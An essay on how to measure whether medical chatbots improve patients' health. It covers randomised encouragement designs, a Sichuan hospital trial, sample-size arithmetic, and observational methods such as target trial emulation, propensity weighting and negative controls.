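A randomised trial can measure whether patients end up healthier for having used a chatbot, whereas tests with written cases only measure how often the chatbot is wrong. In a trial, chance decides who gets the chatbot, so the two groups start out alike, apart from chance differences, in how ill they are, how much they worry and which doctors they can see. The group without the chatbot does whatever it normally would, so its results supply the counterfactual.

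Randomising access to ChatGPT is difficult in practice because it is free and already on people's phones. Researchers can't stop one group from using it or make the other group use it.

### Offering access instead of imposing use

They can randomise an offer instead, such as a link to a chatbot, a free subscription or a reminder to use one. This is called an encouragement design. Let Z be 1 for people who get the offer and 0 for people who don't, and let Y be their health. The intention-to-treat effect is

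E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0],

the average result of everyone with the offer minus the average result of everyone without it. People who ignore the offer stay in the first group. Dropping them would undo the randomisation, because those who accept an offer differ from those who don't.

The intention-to-treat effect is the right quantity for a health service that is deciding whether to send out links. It understates what the chatbot does to the people who use it, because it averages over those who never opened it. To get the effect on users, divide the population into three types. Some people use a chatbot with or without the offer, some don't use one either way, and a share s use one only if they get the offer. If the offer itself does nothing, the first two types have the same results in both groups and cancel out of the comparison. What remains is

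intention-to-treat effect = s × effect on people who use it because of the offer.

The share s is the difference in take-up, meaning the share who use a chatbot with the offer minus the share who use one without it. Therefore

effect on users = intention-to-treat effect / difference in take-up.

Suppose 30% of people offered a chatbot use one, compared with 10% of people not offered one, and the offer lowers the rate of late diagnosis from 5% to 4%. The offer raises use by 20 percentage points, so the effect on users is a fall in late diagnosis of 1 / 0.20 = 5 percentage points.

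The intention-to-treat effect depends on little more than a fair lottery, but the division needs further assumptions. The offer must affect health only by getting people to use the chatbot, and it must not discourage anyone who would otherwise have used a chatbot. One person's offer also must not change another person's results, as it might if doctors learned from patients who had used the chatbot and then treated everyone differently.

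### A trial in a Sichuan hospital

*Directional AI Advice*, by Yuyu Chen, Hongbin Li and colleagues, reports the most informative trial so far, which ran at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the trial to an exposed group and the other 62 to an unexposed group. Whenever a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, a lottery decided whether the patient received a link to a medical chatbot. Patients of unexposed doctors never received one. Randomising doctors was meant to detect spillovers, and randomising patients was meant to measure the effect of the link among patients of the same doctor.

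The chatbot ran on a large language model that a startup had adapted for health questions. Patients booked about a day ahead on average, so they had time to use it before their consultation, which typically lasted nine minutes. Their average age was 45, and 44% were farmers. The hospital's patients are mostly rural and have had little contact with digital technology, so few were likely to be using AI already.

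The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to exposed doctors, 5,828 with the link and 5,838 without. Patients used the chatbot before 998 (17.1%) of the visits with the link. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors were more likely to use it, so age and work would have confounded a direct comparison of users with non-users.

The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

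| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of the offer | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −26.7 (−34.0 to −19.4) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.8) | −12.9 (−21.1 to −4.7) |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) | −8.9 (−16.2 to −1.6) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.3) | +16.1 (+7.1 to +25.1) |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to +0.2) | −7.0 (−14.8 to +0.8) |

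Patients with the link received fewer prescriptions and more tests. Spending on medicines fell and spending on tests appeared to rise, and total spending hardly changed. The fall in return visits is only marginally significant, and not even that once the researchers allow for similarities among patients of the same doctor. The fall is also ambiguous because the records cover one hospital, so a dissatisfied patient who went elsewhere counts as someone who did not return.

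Some patients came more than once and could draw a different lottery result each time. When the researchers kept only each patient's first visit, prescriptions still fell by 3.7 points and testing still rose by 3.6 points.

### How large is the effect on users?

For prescriptions, dividing gives 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 points. That is a very large effect, given that the average user exchanged little more than one message and reply with the chatbot per visit.

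The link lowered prescribing by about 10.4 points among doctors who said that patients' outside knowledge was very helpful to them, compared with 3.5 points among the others. If take-up among the first group's patients was also about 17%, the same division gives a fall of 61 points among users. That would take prescribing from roughly nine patients in ten to three in ten, which is hard to believe, although chance may have inflated the figure for this subgroup.

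One possible explanation is that the hospital also sent these patients a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot. The trial's registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), describes prompting patients to learn about their conditions and prepare for their visits, while the control group got only the usual appointment confirmation. Some patients may have prepared without opening the chatbot. If the message lowered prescribing by 1 point among the 83% who never used the chatbot, those patients would account for 0.83 of the 4.6 points. The effect on users would then be (4.6 − 0.83) / 0.171 ≈ 22 points instead of 27. Future trials could avoid this problem by sending both groups the same advice to prepare and giving only one group the chatbot link.

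The 4.6-point estimate is therefore much more reliable than the 27-point estimate. The offer clearly changed what happened in consultations, but the size of the change among users is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

### What the chatbot told patients

The chat logs help explain why prescriptions and tests moved in opposite directions. Two thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a cause. Patients brought up ordinary medicines in 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies.

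The researchers used GPT-4o to classify what the chatbot said about tests and medicines. When the chatbot mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended it without caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for ordinary medicines, 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Patients therefore arrived having read encouragement to get tested and warnings about drugs, and their care shifted toward tests and away from drugs.

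The researchers attribute this slant to AI companies' fear of liability. A company that recommends a drug risks a lawsuit if the drug does harm, while somebody else bears the cost of a needless test. The researchers sent the same opening messages to six other models. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medicines without caution between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers argue that a neutral reading of the medical evidence would not vary so much between companies.

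That argument reasonably explains the strength of the warnings, though some of the variation comes from the classification, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations. It explains the basic pattern less convincingly, because a careful doctor who could not examine a patient would also suggest tests before drugs. Whatever the motive, a company's choice about how cautiously its chatbot discusses medicines can change what thousands of patients receive, even if every answer is accurate.

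### Other patients, later visits and trust

The researchers found no difference in care, during the trial or afterwards, between the control patients of doctors exposed to chatbot users and the patients of unexposed doctors. This suggests that seeing chatbot users didn't change doctors' habits, which supports the main comparison, but only at a low level of exposure, because fewer than 9% of the visits to exposed doctors in the main analysis followed any use of the chatbot. Doctors might adapt if a third of their patients arrived with an AI's opinion. The design also can't detect effects that all the groups share, such as a longer queue at the laboratory.

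The researchers followed the same patients' visits from October to December 2025. By then prescribing no longer differed between patients who had received the link and those who hadn't. Testing was still 1.6 points higher among those who had received it, a marginally significant difference. The links had expired long before, so any lasting effect must come from what patients had learned or from other AI tools they had started to use.

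Patients with the link seemed less happy with their care. Among those who answered a survey, 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86% in the other groups, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. Only 13% of patients answered, and those with the link were less likely to, so these differences may partly reflect who replied. Hospital records show no clear difference in whether patients bought the medicines or completed the tests that doctors had ordered. Exposed doctors were somewhat more likely to report that patients described their symptoms very clearly, but also reported lower compliance.

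### What the trial reveals about net health

*Directional AI Advice* provides strong evidence that a chatbot can change care, but does not show whether patients became healthier. The researchers decline to say whether the changes did more good than harm. Doctors in China widely overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients probably avoided a useless drug, but others may have gone without one they needed. The extra tests may have found disease or wasted money.

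Whether the net health effect is positive or negative depends on facts the trial did not collect. For every 1,000 patients with the link, about 46 fewer left with a prescription and 27 more had a test. Suppose one in twenty of the missing prescriptions was necessary and one in ten of the extra tests found a treatable problem. Then 2.3 patients would have lost a drug they needed and 2.7 would have had a problem found. These nearly balance, before counting avoided side effects. The true shares are unknown, but doctors could estimate them by reviewing a sample of records from both groups without knowing which patients had received the link.

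The registration listed hospital admissions and follow-up visits as indicators of health. The published results include follow-up visits but not admissions, though the trial was too small for admissions data to have been informative.

A more basic limitation is that every patient in the trial had already booked an appointment. Almost all of them belong to the "either way" group in the earlier table, who seek care with or without AI, so the trial can't show how many people a chatbot persuades to see a doctor or to stay at home. Patients with the link were no more likely to miss their appointments, but this is a small test of deterrence, since someone who has chosen a doctor and paid for a visit is much harder to deter than someone still wondering whether a symptom matters. The trial also left out children and the roughly one third of outpatients who walked in without booking online, who may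 have had more urgent problems.

### Following advice and feeling better

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied people who had not booked anything. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team randomised 2,302 British adults to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal matter they had chosen from health, careers or relationships. In the ninth, the control, they talked about hobbies.

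Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 73.0% of those who had talked about health. People were about as likely to report following advice with serious consequences as trivial advice.

These figures probably overstate how often people act on medical advice. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although they had only talked to it about hobbies, so people evidently said yes easily. Some may have already intended to do what the chatbot suggested, and nobody checked what participants did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* covers experiments in which people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a doctor's.

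The advice did not make people feel better. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the groups no longer differed. The trial measured well-being by combining scores from questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and similar feelings, so the results would not reflect a clot found early or a drug interaction missed. Since the control group also talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

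People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't, but this was also true when the advice was about hobbies. Motivated people are probably more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is. Without randomisation, this difference could be mistaken for an effect of the advice.

### Other trials

Few other trials of chatbots for patients have measured health. The clearest success comes from *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a 2024 trial in China. It randomised 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, to a vaccine chatbot or usual care. Within two weeks, 7.1% of the daughters in the chatbot classes had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it, compared with 1.8% in the other classes. Parents with the chatbot were also more likely to have consulted a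 health professional about the vaccine (49.1% against 17.6%).

Unlike the Sichuan trial, this trial includes people whom a chatbot prompts to seek care. Vaccination is not itself a health outcome, but it reliably prevents disease. However, the result is weak evidence about general chatbots, because this one addressed a single decision with a known right answer. Such a chatbot is beneficial whenever the action it encourages is good for nearly all its users, whereas ChatGPT has to work out whether a particular headache needs a doctor.

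Trials with patients who are already ill are smaller or less conclusive. In *Feasibility and Preliminary Effectiveness of the ChulaCancer Mobile Chatbot for Supportive Care*, a pilot trial with chemotherapy patients, those with the chatbot reported less fatigue and made fewer unscheduled hospital visits, but the difference in visits was not significant, and the usual-care group made only seven. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviews nine studies. Five measured blood pressure, with mixed results. One programme increased the share of patients with controlled blood pressure for at least a year, while two comparisons with a control group found no significant difference. Some chatbots in this literature follow fixed rules and are not language models, including one described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease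 Care* that monitors blood pressure.

Larger trials have tended to measure outcomes that are easier to assess than health. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomised 2,113 people in China and measured health awareness. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial in which 13,917 Fitbit users talked to one of five versions of an AI that assesses symptoms. The trial measured diagnostic accuracy and had no group without AI. Such a trial can identify the best version but can't show whether that version is better than no AI.

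Google's trial of a chatbot that prepares people for a doctor's visit has the same limitation, because its control group used a simpler chatbot. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.8% of survey respondents who used the full version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the simpler one. Clinicians who rated the same conversations did not reliably favour the ones that patients liked, so feeling prepared is a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

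That trial also lost most of its participants quickly. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started and 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis. They call this a modified intention-to-treat analysis, but it excludes 87% of the people they randomised. Only 95 follow-up surveys came back after 14 days, and just 59 of those recorded a visit to a clinician.

### How many people a trial needs

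Serious health outcomes are uncommon, and a chatbot probably changes them only slightly, so trials that measure them have to be very large. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the risk without the chatbot and d is the change in risk that the researchers want to detect. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

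Suppose 10% of a group of older, chronically ill people go into hospital each year, and using a chatbot would lower that to 9.5%. The change is 0.5 percentage points, so the trial needs

16 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.005² = 57,600 people per group

if everyone with the offer uses the chatbot and nobody else does. If the difference in take-up is only 17.1 points, as in Sichuan, the change across the whole group shrinks to 0.005 × 0.171 = 0.000855. Because the formula squares this number, the trial must be 34 times as large.

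| Difference in take-up | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 100 points | 57,600 |
| 80 points | 90,000 |
| 50 points | 230,400 |
| 17.1 points | about 2 million |

A trial in a healthier population would need even more people. If the risk fell from 1% to 0.95%, it would need about 634,000 per group at full take-up.

The same rule shows that the Sichuan trial could have revealed little about serious outcomes. If 2% of its patients would have gone into hospital within some period without the chatbot, about 5,800 visits per group would have been enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.7 percentage points. But even if the chatbot had prevented every admission among its users, the change across the whole group would have been only 2 × 0.171 = 0.34 percentage points, so a result of "no significant difference" would have been almost uninformative.

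*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of AI for clinicians in Kenya. It covered 9,691 patients, about 2% of whom had a treatment failure within 14 days. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure with the AI to 8% higher odds, so even a trial of that size could not distinguish a large benefit from a small harm.

Raising take-up is usually cheaper than recruiting millions of people. Researchers could offer the chatbot when someone is looking for advice, for example when they open an insurer's app to report a new symptom, instead of sending a link to everyone. They could also enrol people at higher risk, or measure something more common than admission, such as whether people with warning signs of a stroke reach a doctor within a day. An insurer or a national health service is well placed to run this trial, because its records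 also cover people who decide not to seek care and later fall ill. An AI company could recruit enough people, but it would need outside health records to measure the result.

### Controls who already use AI

The Sichuan researchers could reasonably assume that few of their patients were using AI. In the United States, roughly a quarter or more of adults use it for health in a typical month, so many people in any control group will use it too. Even in Sichuan, doctors guessed that 16% of the patients who were not given access had used AI before their visits. Such guesses are unreliable, but some of these patients probably had used it.

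If some people in the control group use a chatbot anyway, the trial is still valid, but its estimand changes. Suppose that 30% of people use a chatbot without an offer and 50% use one with it. The comparison then measures the effect on the 20% who use it because of the offer. The 30% who would use it anyway are in both groups, so they don't contribute to the difference. Any effect that AI medical advice has on the population today comes from its use by this 30%. They may differ greatly from people who need an invitation, so applying the trial's result to them is an extrapolation.

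To learn about existing users, researchers would have to pay a random half of a group of volunteers not to ask AI about their health for a month. Researchers could check the volunteers' phones to see whether they complied. Volunteers willing to stop may depend on AI less than other users, and a month is short, but this design would at least measure the effect among people who chose to use AI themselves.

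### Time, new models and safety

A follow-up of two or three weeks, as in several of these trials, is long enough to reveal a missed infection but not a missed cancer. Researchers can extend it cheaply if participants agree at the start to let them consult their medical records for several years. The Sichuan trial followed participants up this way at three to six months, but used only one hospital's records.

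By the time long-term results arrive, the chatbot will have changed. Google's trial used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from November 2025 to May 2026, which makes the result easy to interpret, though it will soon be out of date. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, with groups of 26 to 28 people, in which the researchers had to retrain one of their models partway through and the chatbot temporarily lost access to the participants' food diaries. Such changes do not bias the comparison, because people with and without the offer are followed over the same weeks, but the result is an average over the versions in use. If researchers record which version each person used and keep enrolling people over time, they can check whether the effect changes as the models change.

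Ethics committees have reason to worry about giving people a product that may mislead them. An encouragement design reduces this concern, since anyone can already use the product and nobody in the control group has to give it up. Participants still need protection, which can change what the trial measures. Luettgau and colleagues had a second AI check each reply and replace potentially harmful ones before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. Removing those replies was right, but it means the trial estimates the effect of a safer chatbot than the one the public uses.

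A filter distorts the net effect more when the harms it blocks are more severe, because a few dangerous answers may account for most of the damage. Researchers could instead leave the chatbot's answers unchanged and monitor the participants. Software could scan each conversation for signs of an emergency and alert a nurse, who would ring the participant if the chatbot had not told them to seek care. The researchers would record each call as a harm that the chatbot might have caused, and an independent committee would stop the trial if one group did clearly worse. The calls would prevent some of the harm that the trial is meant to measure, so doctors would have to judge what would probably have happened without each call.

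## Comparing users with non-users

Trials need enormous numbers of people to detect an effect on serious illness. Observational studies, which compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, are cheaper and can draw on existing records. They can also include people who use AI without an invitation, for whom an encouragement trial can't estimate an effect. Their weakness is that users and non-users differ before either group gets any advice.

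### When illness leads people to use AI

Illness is often the biggest difference between users and non-users. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey, 25% of US adults said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. People with symptoms are more likely to be hospitalized, whatever a chatbot tells them.

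An example shows how much confounding by indication can distort a comparison. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's health, and 30% of users but 10% of non-users have a serious new symptom. The risk of hospitalisation is 10% for people with the symptom and 1% for everyone else.

| | Users | Users hospitalised | Non-users | Non-users hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious new symptom | 300 | 30 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
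| No such symptom | 700 | 7 (1%) | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 37 (3.7%) | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) |

Users have 3.7 / 1.9 ≈ 1.95 times the risk of non-users. A newspaper could accurately report that AI users are almost twice as likely to go to hospital, even though AI caused none of these visits.

Now suppose that AI advice prevents 20% of users' hospitalisations, whether or not the users have the symptom. The users' risk falls from 3.7% to 2.96%, but the ratio is still 2.96 / 1.9 ≈ 1.56, so a helpful product looks harmful. AI would have to prevent almost half of users' hospitalisations before this comparison showed any benefit.

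Researchers can recover the true effect in this example by stratifying, or comparing users with non-users separately among people with and without the symptom. Among people with the symptom, the risk is 8% for users and 10% for non-users. Among people without it, the risk is 0.8% for users and 1% for non-users. The risk ratio is 0.8 in both groups.

Stratifying works this well only because the groups in the example differ in only one way, and the researchers can see that difference. Real records miss many symptoms. Suppose AI has no effect, and records show the symptom for only 60% of the people who have it. Among people with no recorded symptom, 120 of the 820 users have it, compared with 40 of the 940 non-users. Users in that group would still have 1.68 times the risk of non-users.

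### Age, education and access to a doctor

Users tend to be younger, which makes AI look better than it is. *Association of Primary Care Access with Health-Related ChatGPT Use* (Ayo-Ajibola, Julien and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,406 members of a US registry of research volunteers. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of using ChatGPT for health (the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it) were 0.11 times as high for people aged 50 or over as for those aged 18 to 35.

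An age gap between users and non-users can heavily bias the comparison. Suppose 10% of users and 40% of non-users are over 50, and the risk of hospitalisation is 4% for people over 50 and 1% for younger people. Even if AI has no effect, the risk is 1.3% for users and 2.2% for non-users, so AI appears to prevent 41% of hospitalisations among users.

Biases in opposite directions may partly cancel, but researchers can't assume they will. They usually know people's ages but often not their symptoms. If they adjust only for age, they remove the bias that favours AI and leave the bias against it, so the adjusted result can be further from the truth than the raw one.

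Age can hide the link between illness and AI use. Alzahrani, Almarghalani and colleagues (2026), in *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, surveyed 735 adults in western Saudi Arabia. Of those with a chronic condition, 60.6% had used ChatGPT for health, compared with 67.3% of those without one, an odds ratio of 0.75. Adjusting for age and other factors raised the odds ratio to 1.75. Chance could explain either figure, but we should expect a reversal if illness makes people consult AI and ill people are mostly older.

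A college degree was associated with lower odds of use among the American volunteers (odds ratio 0.61), but a bachelor's degree was associated with higher odds in the Saudi survey (1.82). Neither sample is nationally representative. Alzahrani and colleagues recruited largely through social media and university email lists, and only 11.2% of the Americans who were invited responded. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that a bias measured in one population runs in the same direction in another.

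Poor access to care also leads people to use AI for medical advice. Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues found that 18.4% of people with a usual source of primary care had used ChatGPT for health in the past six months, compared with 25.5% of people without one (adjusted odds ratio 0.56). Use was higher, at 30–33%, among people who usually got their care from urgent care clinics, emergency departments or veterans' hospitals. People who rely on an emergency department for ordinary care will make more emergency visits than people with a family doctor, whether or not they use ChatGPT.

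This association may exist because having a doctor reduces the need for ChatGPT, as Ayo-Ajibola and colleagues suggest, or because people who get used to ChatGPT stop looking for a doctor. The survey measured ChatGPT use and access to a doctor at the same time, so it can't show which came first. The published demographic counts also contain either an error or an unexplained change of definition, because the counts for people without a usual source of care add up to 1,206, although that group is supposed to contain 1,061 people.

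Access to care probably causes less bias than symptoms do. In this survey, about 52% of ChatGPT users had no usual source of care, compared with about 42% of non-users. If 30% of people without a usual source and 20% of people with one visit an emergency department in a year, a chatbot that had no effect on emergency visits would appear to raise them by only about 4%. A confounder has to differ greatly between the groups and strongly affect the outcome to produce a large error.

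### Anxiety, reverse causation and missing non-users

People who worry about illness look up their health more and may also see doctors more. In *Relationship Between Adolescent Health Anxiety and Health-Related Internet Use*, Svestkova, Smahel and Dedkova (2025) surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents three times, six months apart, in 2021 and 2022. Adolescents with more health anxiety used the internet for health much more often. The surveys took place before ChatGPT's release, so they cover ordinary internet use.

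Svestkova and colleagues then separated each adolescent's changes over time from their usual level. An increase in internet use predicted more anxiety six months later across both intervals among adolescents who started with medium anxiety, but only across the first interval among those who started with low anxiety. Rising anxiety also predicted more internet use in these two groups, but only across the second interval. Among the most anxious adolescents, neither predicted the other.

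The strong overall association doesn't mean that looking things up makes the most anxious people worse. The within-person results are better evidence of an effect, but they have two limitations. A relative's illness could have increased both worry and searching, and only 1,102 of the 2,500 adolescents completed all three surveys. If a study measured AI users' anxiety only after they started using AI, researchers could not tell whether the anxiety led to the use or resulted from it.

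Reverse causation means the outcome leads to the exposure. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults said they use chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 20% to help understand lab results. These people are already in contact with the health system when they ask. In a survey that covers AI use and hospital stays over the same year, the hospitalized users will include patients who first opened ChatGPT after they got home.

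The resulting error can be larger than the one in the table above. Suppose that 30% of 10,000 people use AI for health, 200 of the 10,000 go to hospital, and AI has no effect. Sixty of the 200 were users beforehand. If 30% of the other 140 start using AI to understand their diagnosis, the survey counts 102 hospitalised users. The apparent risk is 3.4% among users and 1.4% among non-users, a ratio of about 2.4. Recording AI use before the outcome prevents this, provided the illness hadn't already begun by then.

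Company data include no non-users, so researchers tend to compare heavy users with light ones. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) describes such a comparison for Ash, an AI for mental health. Active users reported better mental and physical health, less use of acute care and better functioning at work than people who had registered but stayed inactive.

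The researchers say that these associations can't be interpreted causally, but they are somewhat encouraged by finding the same pattern across largely independent outcomes. We would also expect that pattern if organised, motivated people are more likely to keep using an app and to do well in other ways. Drug researchers see the same problem in placebo groups, where patients who take their pills faithfully tend to outlive those who don't.

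### AI use and belief in vaccine myths

In KFF's May 2026 poll, 35% of adults who used AI for health at least weekly said it was probably or definitely true that measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism. Among adults who never used AI for health, 20% said so. The association between AI use and belief in vaccine myths remained significant after KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship.

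Weekly users make up 20% of some 264 million adults, so if AI use caused the whole 15-point difference, it would have persuaded about 8 million people. But the poll asked about beliefs and AI use at the same time, so it can't show which came first. People who already suspect that vaccines are dangerous may go to a chatbot because they don't trust what a doctor would say.

Social media use or the lack of a trusted doctor could also explain the difference. KFF doesn't name either among its controls for the AI result. Among people who used social media for health at least weekly, 37% believed the MMR myth, compared with 16% of those who never did, and many people may use both social media and AI. KFF also found that 46% of adults without a provider they trust believed that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of those with one.

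KFF reports that weekly AI users were more likely to believe the myths about measles and mRNA vaccines, but doesn't report the same for the myth about COVID-19 deaths. This fits less well with a general distrust of medicine, which should raise belief in every vaccine myth. It might mean that AI affects particular beliefs, or it might be chance.

Experiments show more reliably how chatbots affect beliefs, and their results are mixed. The vaccine chatbot in the Chinese trial led more parents to have their daughters vaccinated against HPV. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* includes a study in which AI-written corrections of vaccine myths sometimes backfired among people with stronger pseudoscientific beliefs. KFF could separate the explanations with a survey that asks the same people about their beliefs before and after they start using AI,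 and compares them with people who don't start.

### Designing the comparison like a trial

Many of these errors come from vague decisions about who counts as a user and when follow-up begins. Target trial emulation requires researchers to make those decisions explicitly. They first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy each part as closely as they can with observational data. Parikh and colleagues recommend the method for studying AI and health.

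For example, to test whether people with new chest or abdominal pain do better if they ask a chatbot or use a search engine, a study might copy the trial as follows.

| Part of the trial | Observational version |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with new chest or abdominal pain, a year of past medical records, and access to both sources |
| Time zero | The moment they first look up the pain |
| Treatment strategies | Ask a chatbot first, or use a search engine first |
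| Assignment | People choose for themselves, and researchers adjust for confounders |
| Outcome | Death or a complication of delayed treatment within 30 days |
| Analysis | Compare 30-day risks according to the first source used |

Eligibility can depend only on what is known at time zero. Starting with everyone who looks up a new pain keeps in the study people who may never get a diagnosis because a chatbot wrongly reassured them. A study limited to people diagnosed with a heart attack or appendicitis would miss them, even though advice matters most for patients with such conditions.

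Time zero matters because a person has to stay out of hospital long enough to become a user. Suppose 1,000 people have new pain, AI has no effect, and 40 go to hospital on the first day without consulting a chatbot. Of the other 960, 240 ask a chatbot later that week. After that, 5% of those 240 and 5% of the remaining 720 go to hospital. If researchers define users as everyone who asked a chatbot during the week, 12 of 240 users (5%) go to hospital, compared with 76 of 760 non-users (10%), so AI appears to halve the risk. Researchers can avoid this error, which epidemiologists call immortal time bias, by classifying people according to what they do at time zero and counting outcomes from then on.

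The strategies refer to the first source a person uses because most people use more than one. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 297 people. Over the previous year, 98% had used a search engine for health information and 21.2% had used a chatbot. Only six people had not used a search engine, so at least 57 of the 63 chatbot users had used both, which leaves no sizeable group of chatbot-only users to study.

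Grouping people by the first source they consult, whatever they do next, resembles the intention-to-treat analysis of a trial. It will understate the difference between the sources if many searchers turn to a chatbot soon afterwards. AI summaries on search pages make the groups even more alike, so the study should record whether the page displayed one.

Researchers should adjust for age, sex, income, education, existing illnesses, access to a doctor, health anxiety, past use of care, trust in doctors and, most importantly, how bad the pain is. They could judge the pain from what people type, but people may describe it in several sentences to a chatbot and in two words to a search engine, which would make the records more complete for chatbot users. It would be fairer to have both groups fill in the same short questionnaire on the severity and timing of their pain before any answer appears.

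Researchers should not adjust for anything the advice may have changed, such as how worried people were afterwards or whether they saw a doctor. If a chatbot helps by leading people to see a doctor, comparing only people who saw one removes that benefit from the estimate. Alzahrani and colleagues adjusted for how useful people thought ChatGPT was. This is reasonable for describing users but would be a mistake in a study of effects, because people's opinions of ChatGPT depend partly on the advice they have received from it.

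Researchers also need to choose the outcome carefully. The earlier example used hospitalisation to keep the arithmetic simple, but a chatbot that gets people with heart attacks to hospital will raise admissions. Death, a burst appendix or lasting heart damage is a clearer sign of harm. Researchers would also count emergency visits that doctors later judge unnecessary. They need records from every hospital in the area and from the death register, because otherwise they would miss people who stay at home and die.

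A good protocol prevents errors of timing and definition. Unmeasured confounders can still bias the comparison, because people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot or a search engine.

### Choosing and weighting the comparison group

People who search the web about a new pain are a better comparison group than people who look up nothing, because they, like AI users, have something to look up. Suppose that 25% of search users in the first example have the serious symptom, compared with 30% of AI users. The search users' risk is then 3.25%, and the apparent risk ratio for an ineffective AI falls from 1.95 to 1.14, which removes most of the bias before any statistical adjustment.

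People take different problems to search engines and chatbots. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, 85% of search users had searched for health conditions or symptoms, while only 54% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about them. Comparing only people with the same new symptom reduces this difference, though people may still choose a chatbot when the problem is more complicated.

Comparing AI with search also changes the estimand. If both sources frighten people into needless visits equally often, the comparison would not show that harm, so the result would be only part of the net effect.

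Propensity weighting can reduce the differences that remain. The propensity score e is a person's probability of using AI, given their measured characteristics. To estimate the effect on users, researchers count each user once and give each non-user a weight of

e / (1 − e).

In the first table, 300 of the 400 people with the symptom use AI, so e is 0.75 and each non-user with the symptom counts as 3 people. Among people without the symptom, e is 700 / 1,600 ≈ 0.44, so each non-user counts as about 0.78 of a person. After weighting, the 100 non-users with the symptom count as 300 people, and the 900 without it count as 700. Their weighted risk is 3.7%, the same as the users' risk, so the comparison no longer shows a false harm.

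With one confounder, weighting makes the same adjustment as stratification, but it can also handle dozens at once, when stratifying would leave most groups nearly empty. It can't balance users and non-users on anything missing from the data. If records show the symptom for only 60% of those who have it, the weighted ratio is 1.26 instead of 1. Weighting also fails when some kinds of people almost never or almost always use AI, because the few exceptions are then weighted to represent hundreds of others.

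Researchers could test their adjustments against the results of a randomised trial. In the Sichuan trial described in *Directional AI Advice*, patients used the chatbot before only some of the visits with a link. Researchers could compare those visits with the rest, adjust for the patients' characteristics, and check whether the result agrees with the randomised estimate. If the two differed greatly, researchers would have reason to doubt the same adjustments where no trial exists, though the randomised estimate of the effect on users is itself uncertain.

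### Looking for the bias that remains

A negative-control outcome is one that the advice can't plausibly affect but that shares some causes with the outcome being studied. Suppose people who asked a chatbot about chest pain later have 1.3 times as many broken wrists as people who searched the web, after the same weighting. The advice can hardly have caused this, so the groups must still differ in some way, such as frailty or how readily they go to hospital. The Ash study could have used this check by asking about something a mental health app is very unlikely to change.

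Comparing rates of broken wrists wouldn't show whether one group had worse chest pain, because broken wrists don't depend on it. Heart attacks already under way when people first looked up the pain would be a better control for that, because the answer can't have caused them. If more people in the chatbot group had one, that group was sicker from the start. This control is still imperfect, because the answer can affect whether anyone diagnoses the heart attack. A negative control can expose a bias, but it usually can't measure the bias precisely enough to correct for it, and finding no difference between the groups doesn't rule out biases that affect only the outcome being studied.

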